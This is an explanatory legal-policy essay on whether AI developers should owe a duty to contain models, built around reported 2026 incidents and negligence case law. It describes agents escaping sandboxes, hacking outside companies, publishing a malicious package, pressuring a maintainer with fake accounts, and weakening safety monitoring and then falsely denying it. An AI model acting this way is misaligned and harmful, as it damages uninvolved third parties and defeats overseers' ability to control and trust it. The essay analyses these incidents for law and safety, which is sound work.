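# Should AI developers have a legal duty to contain their models in testing and deployment?

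## What a duty to contain AI models would cover

Containment means the technical and organisational measures that keep a model's actions within the systems its operator has authorised. The operator is whoever sets the model to work, whether the company that trained it, a business customer or a private user. Containment became a legal topic in the summer of 2026, when several organisations disclosed that frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) had reached outsiders' computers during tests. In the best-known case, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Existing law applies to such events to some extent, but people disagree about whether it is enough or whether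 developers, the companies that train these models, should have a specific duty to contain them.

### How a model comes to act on other people's computers

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command, opening a web page or logging in with a password. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, takes it, observes the result and adjusts, repeating until it finishes the task or needs a human's input. Nobody scripts these steps in advance. Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model; the harness, meaning the instructions and guardrails it runs under; the tools, such as an email account; and the environment, which determines what files, websites and systems it can reach. Containment works mainly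 on the parts around the model. A model that can write a working break-in script does little harm with it on a machine with no network connection or stored passwords, but on an employee's laptop the same model may be able to reach whatever the employee can.

Developers have been widening their models' reach. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service is now routine, though the company would have refused outright a year earlier. The post divides the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have lowered the likelihood, but the possible damage grows with the agent's abilities. This matters to the legal argument because a potential disaster, even a rare one, can seem to justify precautions that would look excessive for a rare nuisance.

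### Why developers test hacking ability with the safeguards off

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers evaluate a model's hacking ability before release to determine what protections it will need. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model counts as critical if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or mount sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, was critical, and paused any work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements.

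The usual cybersecurity test is a capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the model gets a fictional scenario and must break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag", by whatever method works. Evaluators often switch off the classifiers, the filters that block dangerous uses of released models, because a blocked attempt would not show what the model itself can do. Some tests use a "helpful-only" version, which also lacks the model's safety training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists testing that does not underestimate a model's full capabilities among the commitments that developers' policies share. A law that banned testing without safeguards would therefore deprive developers of the measurements they use to design those safeguards.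 But Anthropic also concedes that such testing is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained, so safety depends mostly on the test environment.

That environment is normally a sandbox. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Rogue* defines it as a supposedly isolated setting for testing what a system can do without exposing the wider internet or third parties to risk. In practice it consists of several barriers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists limits on the model's privileges, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and network perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI then has its strongest models look for a way out. Passwords and access keys need limits too, because a written policy does not stop an agent from acting. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override*, a commentary, recommends credentials that cover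 only the task and expire, with software outside the model checking each action against explicit permissions.

Sandboxes also vary widely in strength. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder describes a scale from 0 to 4. At 0, nothing enforces the boundary, at 1, the program inside can ignore it, and at 4, the boundary is structural. So a developer's statement that it ran a model "in a sandbox" would prove very little in court.

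### Evaluation, internal deployment and release

OpenAI divides a model's life into research, when staff train and test it in sandboxes; internal deployment, when employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, when other people and organisations get it. The model's access tends to widen at each stage. Internal deployment can last a long time. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch, and that Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking ability, for at least six weeks before announcing it.

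Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment, so legislators would have to choose a definition. One existing definition covers only systems available exclusively to the organisation that developed them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject it because it omits released models that a developer also uses for safety-critical work. They focus instead on "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. That approach suits disclosure, their subject, but would be less suited to a containment duty, because an agent that books meetings or answers suppliers' emails performs no privileged task yet regularly deals with people outside the company. For containment, it makes more sense to define internal deployment as any use of a model inside the company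 that developed it, whether or not the company has released the model.

After a model is released, customers choose its tasks and connect it to tools, so the operator and the developer are often different companies.

### The question, and what it leaves out

A legal duty to contain AI models would require developers to keep their models, during testing and deployment, from acting on outsiders' systems in ways the operator did not intend. The duty would fall on the developer because a model cannot be bound by it. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, for example, makes it an offence for a "person" to gain unauthorised access to a computer, and Mondaq's *OpenAI And "Escaping" Models* points out that English law has not given AI legal personhood. A model also has no assets to pay damages.

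The duty would protect people who never agreed to take part. Companies routinely stress-test unreleased products, usually without putting outsiders at risk. But in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a nonprofit that develops AI control standards, compared AI testing to a test flight in which a new aircraft crashes on people who were not passengers.

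A containment failure is an event in which a model acts on systems outside those authorised, whether or not it had to get past a barrier. The definition includes both because only some of the 2026 cases were escapes. OpenAI's models exploited a flaw to get out, whereas Anthropic's used an internet connection that a misconfiguration had left open. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately switched on internet access so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* stresses that no model escaped its sandbox, even though agents went on to target real people. The network permitted the traffic, but the agents were authorised to act only on a simulated network, as OpenAI (2026) noted in its own account of the episode. Whether containment failed therefore depends on the limits the operator intended. Those limits can be hard to prove, since AISI had not told the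 agents what they could and could not do with the open internet.

Three other duties are closely related to this one. The first is to protect a model's weights, the numerical values that make up the trained model, from theft. In a theft, someone takes the model, whereas in a containment failure the model usually stays on the developer's machines but its actions reach outside them. The safeguards overlap only partly. The Coder executive's TechRadar column notes that the five security levels published by RAND, a research institute, deal with stolen weights and do not show whether an agent's sandbox will hold. A developer would breach both duties if its model copied its own weights to an outside server. Delaney and colleagues point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already covers this case by asking signatories to guard against "(self-)exfiltration".

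Preventing misuse is separate from containment because a misuser intends the harm. According to a summary by the legal blog Inside Privacy, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates malicious use from malfunctions, in which systems fail or operate outside intended parameters. If a criminal directs an agent to attack a hospital and the agent complies, the developer's filters may have failed, but the agent did not act outside its operator's instructions.

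Alignment, which means training a model to behave well, is the hardest to separate from containment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines from September 2026 that list alignment training, containment and monitoring as separate pillars. In a later assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic concluded that they would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, but also that its models should have behaved properly once isolation failed. The distinction matters to lawmakers because an inspector can check whether a test machine reaches the internet, while good behaviour is much harder to certify. Anthropic's own pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as that seen in the incidents.

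### Four questions about any duty to contain

Anyone drafting such a duty has to decide who owes it, to whom, what it requires, and what happens if it is breached. A hypothetical case illustrates these choices.

A developer wants to know whether an unreleased model can break into an office network. It hires an evaluation partner, an outside firm that builds and runs such tests. The partner simulates the network of a small haulage company and gives the model the task of copying a payroll file, but an engineer there forgets to block outgoing email. After failing to get in by other routes, the model searches for the company's name and finds a real haulier that shares it. It emails the haulier's accounts clerk, posing as the IT desk, and the clerk replies with a password. The model logs in and copies the real payroll file, and the haulier spends £30,000 investigating the breach.

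A duty to contain AI models would need to specify who owes it. Mondaq lists the developer, the tester, the host of the systems and any third party that left systems or credentials exposed as parties that might be blamed. In the haulier's case, the partner made the mistake, but the developer supplied a model with its filters off. If only the developer owed the duty, the haulier would know whom to sue. Dividing the duty would shift some of the cost to the partner, but the two companies might then blame each other.

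The developer might owe the duty only to the haulier, or also to the employees whose pay details leaked. It might instead owe the duty to the public at large, with a regulator enforcing it. The state could then punish the developer, but the haulier might get no compensation unless the statute also let victims sue.

The developer's obligations can vary even more. A duty of reasonable care requires the precautions that a careful developer would have taken, and the parties would argue over whether those include testing the mail route. If a rule forbids live connections without safeguards during tests, the developer breaks it before the agent sends anything. If the duty is to achieve a result, in this case no contact with outsiders, the developer breaches it when the agent sends the email. Two existing statutes, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are less demanding. They require frontier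 developers to describe how they reduce risk and to follow their own plan, but Delaney and colleagues point out that neither sets a minimum standard for the plan. A developer whose plan never mentioned outgoing email could leave email open and still comply with the plan.

As for consequences, a breach might lead to compensation, a fine, an order to stop testing or, in extreme cases, prosecution.

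Courts make some legal duties and legislatures make others. The duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming certain others. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, judges have built it up one lawsuit at a time. A court-made duty therefore develops only when somebody sues, and AFP's *When Rogue AI Launches A Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive said his company would not sue for now. A legislature writes a statutory duty in advance, and can list exact measures and give a regulator power to inspect.

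Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, but strict liability applies however careful the defendant was. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that some people want AI companies held strictly liable when an agent breaks out and causes damage, while others would first ask whether the company was careless or the event was an unavoidable accident.

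Rules also differ in when they apply. Required network checks, audits and licences apply before any harm occurs, and even if none ever does. Liability applies afterwards, although the prospect of paying damages may change what a company does beforehand. This difference does not exactly match the one between courts and legislatures, since a legislature can enact strict liability, which applies only after a loss.

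The haulier's case comes out differently under each kind of rule. The results would also change if the email had bounced, making the incident a near miss that harmed no one, or if the partner had blocked email properly and the agent had got out through a software flaw that no one knew existed.

| Rule | Email left open, message bounces | Email left open, clerk replies | Unknown flaw, clerk replies |
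|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | No loss, so no damages | Damages, if a careful firm would have blocked email | Probably no damages |
| Strict liability | No loss, so no damages | Damages | Damages |
| Statutory duty of reasonable containment | Possible fine or order | Fine or order, and damages if the statute lets victims sue | No breach if precautions were reasonable |
| Mandatory incident reporting | A report, if the rule covers near misses | A report | A report |

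Every entry for damages depends on the haulier finding out what happened, and it might not. When Anthropic reviewed its test records in July 2026, it found break-ins at three organisations, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed them. A rule that only requires the developer to report would not compensate the haulier, but if the report reaches the haulier, it may be the reason the haulier claims damages at all.

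## The containment failures disclosed in 2026

### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, unlike the haulier. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on July 16, described how an autonomous AI agent system had taken many thousands of actions and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. By then the company had closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, brought in forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement, but it still did not know whose model had carried out the attack.

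The agents belonged to OpenAI and were supposed to be working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises in which a model must exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a flag. OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to a research model it never meant to release, and a smaller part to its GPT-5.6 Sol model. The company had switched off its classifiers. For this evaluation, it was also not running its monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

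Most of the agents that looked for another way were stuck on the 198 exercises that OpenAI's models had never solved. They exploited previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's research systems to get onto the internet. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first disclosure, on July 21, that the models had inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers. Most of the agents already had their flags, but some had read online that the grading software also checked how a model obtained them. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, and a few declined to join in.

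The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, collected credentials and took a limited amount of private data. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents also used login details exposed online to enter four accounts at four other services, and relayed traffic through one of them. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Keith Porcaro (2026), who teaches law at Duke University, considered the data loss reported by late July fairly benign because it amounted to answers for a benchmark. He added that it was easy to imagine agents hitting more sensitive targets.

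OpenAI was slow to recognise its own part. The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines on July 11. An OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity on July 19, staff linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on July 21. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had received an alert. Porcaro, relying on Reuters, puts the delay at nearly a week. Hugging Face spent that time investigating an unknown attacker. The commercial AI models it first tried blocked its requests because their filters could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker, so it ran an openly available model on its own machines.

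In late May, before the attack, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. In early July, heavy agent activity crashed an internal service. Security staff fixed the flaws they found and evaluations resumed, but the leaders of that response did not recognize the message board's significance. By July 8 the agents were back online. Anyone trying to show that OpenAI was careless will probably focus more on those six weeks than on the attack itself, because some of its staff had already seen the sandbox fail.

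KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI disclosed a separate incident one day before it disclosed the Hugging Face escape. Another pre-release model had got out of its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI had paused that model.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, where it found three incidents and later a fourth. All four occurred in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an evaluation partner. The prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet and neither company had noticed. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models ran without the classifiers and misuse monitoring that accompany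 Anthropic's released products, though the three in the July report had received their safety training.

Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious harm. Its fictional target shared a name with a real company, and in four runs the model failed to reach the simulated target and attacked the real company instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic reported in a September follow-up that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning, but it never stopped for that reason.

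Claude Mythos 5 harmed outside parties during its exercise. A made-up company's instructions told new staff to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for such packages. The model published a malicious package under that name, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in the hour or so before PyPI's automatic defences removed it. One was a scanner at a security company that checks new packages for malware. The package sent back the security company's credentials, which the model used to get into one of its databases. Early on, the model had written in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it then concluded that everything around it was simulated.

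The third model, an internal research prototype, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped after it determined that the company was not part of the exercise. In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic's first search missed the records of this incident. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator investigating the incidents, and the company disclosed the case on September 9. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

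Anthropic acted quickly once it began its review on July 23. It halted all its cyber evaluations that day, identified the three incidents the next day, and contacted Irregular and the victims on July 27. Before the review, though, the January incident had gone unnoticed for half a year and the oldest of the other three for about three months. The victims that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed either, so a victim's silence is poor evidence that a test stayed inside its sandbox.

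The company also changed its mind about what had gone wrong. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had been given false information about their surroundings. It withdrew much of that in September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. It concluded that the models' reasoning had leaned towards treating the internet as fake, and that they were reckless in pursuit of the task. Both accounts can be true of the same incident, and a court would have to consider both that somebody left the connection open and that the model then did things a careful human tester would not have done.

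### One test partner and four developers

Irregular's tests led to similar incidents involving three other developers. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the hack on August 5, after Mann's report (Fortune, 2026). It blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had let the model reach the internet.

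OpenAI disclosed its own Irregular case at about the same time, and it was almost identical to what happened with Opus 4.7. Simon Willison, a software developer who keeps a running record of such incidents on his weblog, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address, the test environment had a connection it should not have had, and the model exploited the real site (Willison, 2026).

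In May, during a test run by Irregular, Google's Gemini model got into three companies' systems. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it had found in a public repository in the other two. Google says the model stopped each time after determining that the company was real. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Willison, Google had known about the intrusions since July but disclosed nothing until the newspaper contacted it in September. Google did not think the hacks warranted disclosure, because the model had caused no harm and had stopped. Google may have described the harm fairly, but without disclosure it was the only one judging that harm.

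Nine incidents at four developers, counting each of Google's intrusions separately, came out of exercises that Irregular built or ran. Irregular may well have been careless, but Anthropic concedes that either side could have checked the connections beforehand or watched the tests as they ran. Irregular told Axios in July that its investigation was still under way (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*).

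### Agents that were allowed online

The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave the models it tested an open internet connection. Between July 25 and 28, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, with the developers' classifiers off. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

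In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and had a second fake account vouch for the first. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it, but inside a secure environment. AISI knows of no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

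On July 28 the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and within about an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. They then told GitHub, which helped remove what the agent had left behind, and they contacted others who were affected. Even so, the agents had been active for up to three days, and the institute had nothing designed to watch the evaluation live. It had also misconfigured some of the prompts, so the challenge appeared unsolvable within its proper limits, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct prompts.

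The OpenAI agent in the Australian case had a much more ordinary task, which was to research public spending on medicine. In June, after failing to get unpublished data from one government institute, it turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts tabled in parliament, says the agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models. It got past the portal's restrictions, read parts of the program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the information "not particularly sensitive". The portal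 was one of at least four Australian government websites that OpenAI's agents breached, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

The government was angrier about the delay in notification than about the data. The tabled documents date the breach to June 19, a month earlier than the date in KBIA's report. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company notified no one until September 10, when it emailed an inbox that the agency running Medicare keeps for security tips from the public. That was 83 days after the breach, and OpenAI had the incident on file for the last 29 of them. Agency staff first saw the message the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email.

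The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained publicly about the wait. But Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) also quotes him saying the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived.

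Other agents caused problems on public websites. Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. According to Willison, agents working on a web-research benchmark discovered that they could edit public wikis and spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages there. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then looked for similar activity on its own sites and found unauthorised edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool and very heavy traffic. Outside researchers have also attributed a May attack on RubyGems, a software repository, to OpenAI's agents. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website, none of which the department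 processed.

In October OpenAI described two recent cases, reported by ABC News, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Because the monitoring was OpenAI's, these cases would not in themselves breach a duty owed only to outsiders. They are still relevant to such a duty, because monitoring is one way a developer finds out that an agent has reached somebody else's computer.

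### Lawsuits and investigations

The legal consequences have been slight so far. Hugging Face has said it has no plans to sue, and in late September the Associated Press still described lawsuits only as a possibility. Anthropic has not named the organisations its models broke into, so the public might never learn of any private settlement with them.

Criminal investigators have also been cautious. According to the Associated Press report *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), the FBI had announced no investigation as of September 24, although Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement in July. The FBI's director suggested to Congress that the bureau would concentrate on people who build models to commit crimes, which would leave out a developer whose test went wrong. Senator Josh Hawley had opened a congressional inquiry, but it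 cannot award compensation to victims.

Australia's federal police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation into the breach because nobody had formally reported a crime. Australia had seemed the most likely place for a prosecution, because the victim was the government and Albanese had said that the inquiry into the breach would consider criminal charges. Head Topics reports that the agent had broken no current law and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. On November 10, the government announced plans for a new regulator and compulsory reporting of future AI breaches, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

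### The cases by cause and setting

Most of these events were not escapes, and Axios corrected its story on Anthropic to make that clear. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) separated the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic from OpenAI's case. The UK and Australian cases belong in neither group, because those agents had internet access and used it beyond its intended purpose.

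| Case | Cause | Setting | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four incidents | No barrier | Test | Bulk download and deletion of data at one company; malicious package on 15 systems |
| OpenAI, Meta and Google models in Irregular's tests | No barrier | Test | Break-ins at outside companies; changes to one company's internal systems |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Barrier overcome | Test | Loss of credentials and limited private data |
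| AISI's evaluation | Access granted and exceeded | Test | None known; attacks on real people failed |
| Medicare portal | Access granted and exceeded | Training or test | Access to non-public files |
| German wiki and Wikimedia sites | Access granted and exceeded | Training or test | Unwanted edits and heavy traffic |
| OpenAI's weakened monitoring | Permission exceeded | Apparently internal use | Weaker safeguards at OpenAI |

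What a developer could have done to prevent a failure depends heavily on its cause. Security executives quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* said that the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents both came from preventable weaknesses in the test environments. This is plausible where there was no barrier, because someone could have checked whether the machines reached the internet. It is less plausible for Hugging Face, where the agents used previously unknown flaws, although OpenAI had warnings from May onwards. Where the operator has granted internet access, the connection is supposed to work, so checking it does not help. The operator has to limit what the agent does with it, but an agent researching medical spending has legitimate reasons to visit a government health website.

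The causes also overlap more than the table shows. The Medicare agent had permission to use the web, but it had to get past the portal's restrictions, which Marles compared to a fence that was not particularly high. To the Australian government this looked like an ordinary break-in, although from OpenAI's side the agent had exceeded the access it was given.

None of the cases in the table began with a customer using a public product. AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and Anthropic considers it unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack and the safeguards are on. But several of the models were less restricted versions of ones that customers use. Developers also found many of these incidents by searching their records of tests and training. Anthropic's widest search drew largely on evaluations, training environments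 and its own red team's work, so it might well have missed a customer's agent that had gained access to someone else's server.

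## What negligence and computer-crime law already require

A court could find that existing negligence law or anti-hacking statutes impose a duty to contain AI models. No court has yet issued a judgment on any of the 2026 incidents, so the argument has to rely on older cases, including two about barges and one about a student's runaway program.

### Whether developers owe strangers any care

Someone suing for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind courts compensate.

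Duty is probably the easiest element of negligence to establish in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. The Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of an AI bill, restates the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care in managing their property. That wording does not limit the duty to customers. Courts are reluctant to make anyone protect strangers from a third party's wrongdoing, but a developer running its own test would struggle to blame a third party, since it started the agent, set the task and switched off the filters. After release, when a customer sets the task, the developer has a better argument that it owes the victim no duty.

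English courts tend to extend the duty of care in small steps from earlier cases. Mondaq's commentary on the Hugging Face attack leaves open whether a developer would owe such a duty.

### Weighing a precaution against the risk

The best-known test for breach comes from a containment failure of an older kind. In January 1944, six barges broke loose from a Manhattan pier shortly after a tug's crew had adjusted their ropes. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in her, and she sank with a cargo of flour. Judge Learned Hand wrote the opinion in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the federal appeals court in New York. Hand reasoned that every vessel will sometimes break from her moorings, so what her owner must do about it depends on three quantities: the probability of a breakaway (P), the gravity of the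 injury that would follow (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

B < P × L.

In a hypothetical case, checking a test network's isolation costs $50,000, and an agent loose on the internet would do $20 million of damage. If the check lowers the chance of that loss by one percentage point, it saves $200,000 on average, and a developer who skips it is careless. If it lowers the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, it saves $20,000, and the developer may reasonably skip it. The check breaks even at a reduction of 0.25 percentage points. The calculation uses the reduction in probability, rather than the total probability, because a precaution that doesn't reduce the danger is worth nothing.

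Whether negligence law requires the check also depends on how many tests it covers. If 50 evaluations share one network and the check removes a 0.1% risk from each, it prevents about $1 million in expected losses and is plainly required. A victim would therefore want the court to count the whole programme, rather than one test at a time as the developer would prefer.

The formula gives a fairly clear result for Anthropic's incidents. An engineer can find out whether a test machine reaches the internet by trying to connect from it, which must cost far less than $50,000. Hand noted that a loose barge is more dangerous when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded. A model with its filters off and orders to break into a computer is similarly more dangerous. Anthropic has conceded that it could have checked the connections itself.

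OpenAI would have a better defence, because its agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about, and searching for every such flaw might cost more than any realistic P × L. But the victim chooses which missing precaution to complain about. *AI Gone Rogue*, a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), reports that the sandbox was cut off from the internet except for one link to third-party software that acted as a proxy. Mondaq adds that this proxy fetched and stored software packages for the agents. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI should have loaded the packages in advance and removed the link, or stopped the evaluations for longer after staff saw agents online in May, since neither step required knowing where the flaws were.

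*Carroll Towing* most closely resembles the 2026 cases on monitoring. Hand applied the formula to whether the owner of the barge *Anna C* should have kept its bargee, the barge's attendant, on board, rather than to the ropes. The bargee had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been on board, he could not have stopped the barges from breaking away, but he would have noticed the leak and called the nearby tugs, which had pumps. The Second Circuit therefore let the owner recover in full for the collision but made it bear a third of the losses from the sinking.

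A court could divide OpenAI's case in the same way. Even if it excused the escape, it might hold OpenAI liable for what its agents did after a working monitor would have exposed them, since OpenAI was not running its monitors on that evaluation. The argument is stronger against Anthropic, because in all four runs Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and anyone reading along could have stopped the model.

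The formula is much less helpful when a precaution is expensive. Nobody has a good estimate of how often a capable agent will escape from a well-built sandbox, or of how much damage a bad escape would do. Two experts could differ by a factor of a hundred on each number, and the outcome of the case would depend on whose estimates the court accepted. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence is an adequate framework at all if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Hand assumed that some vessels will break loose despite their owners' care. When that happens, negligence law leaves the injured party to bear the loss.

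### Why common practice is no defence

A developer could be found negligent even if everyone tested models the same way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit held tug owners liable after two coal barges sank in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. The tugs had no working radio receivers and so missed a forecast that would have sent them to shelter. The owners argued that they had followed common practice, and only one towing line did supply its tugs with radios. Hand, again writing for the court, said that common practice is usually sensible but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged", and that courts have the last word on what care requires.

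In *The T.J. Hooper*, the tug owners relied on the tugs' masters to carry their own radios, which the owners neither supplied nor inspected. Four AI developers relied on Irregular in a rather similar way. Their shared reliance shows what the custom was, but under that decision it would not excuse any of them.

The judgment also allows one careful company to raise the standard for its competitors. Hand thought that when some owners considered a radio necessary, a court could at least say they were right and the others too slack. OpenAI now has its strongest models search its sandboxes for ways out, so a victim could cite that practice against a developer that doesn't do the same. The developer could reply that the search makes sense only for companies with models that strong, and the court would then have to weigh the burden of the search against the probability and size of the harm.

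### Foreseeability after July 2026

Negligence law does not hold people responsible for dangers that nobody could reasonably have expected. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack "unprecedented". Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that OpenAI could rely on the lack of precedent if someone sued it, but that later defendants could not. He said that proving a company could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

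Even OpenAI's claim that the incident was novel has weaknesses. A victim generally has to show that the kind of harm was foreseeable, but not the exact way it happened. OpenAI was testing whether its models could break into computers, and its own staff had already seen agents get online. A blog post by seldo, *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, adds that OpenAI had co-authored a paper predicting this behaviour. By July 30, the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) was advising that an agent going rogue was only a matter of time.

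Anthropic's January incident and Google's in May came before OpenAI's July 21 announcement, so both companies can still claim some surprise. AISI began its runs on July 25, four days after the announcement and two days after Anthropic had halted its own cyber evaluations, and it deliberately left internet access open. If one of its agents had caused serious harm, AISI would have struggled to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

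### Causation, and losses that negligence may not cover

The victim must also show that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the master of one tug testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard the evening forecast, and the court accepted that a radio would have saved the barges. Anthropic has made a similar admission by concluding that its incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments. OpenAI could contest causation more easily, for example by arguing that its agents would have found another flaw without the proxy. A court would have unusually good evidence on this question because the agents left records of their reasoning and commands, but the developer holds most of those records, and the victim would have to demand them through litigation.

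A victim's own carelessness can reduce its damages, as it did for the owner of the *Anna C*. Hugging Face had exploitable flaws on its servers, and Australia's Medicare portal apparently had weak restrictions. A developer would surely cite these weaknesses in its defense, but a company does not need perfectly secure systems to recover some damages.

Damage may be the hardest element for the victims of 2026 to establish. Under the economic loss rule, courts generally refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence when the defendant has hurt nobody and damaged none of the claimant's property. The rule exists because one careless act can cost many people money, and liability for all of it would have no obvious limit. California's Supreme Court applied the rule in 2019 after a gas well leaked near Los Angeles and thousands of residents moved away for months. Local businesses lost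 their customers but could not recover in negligence, because the gas had not damaged their premises.

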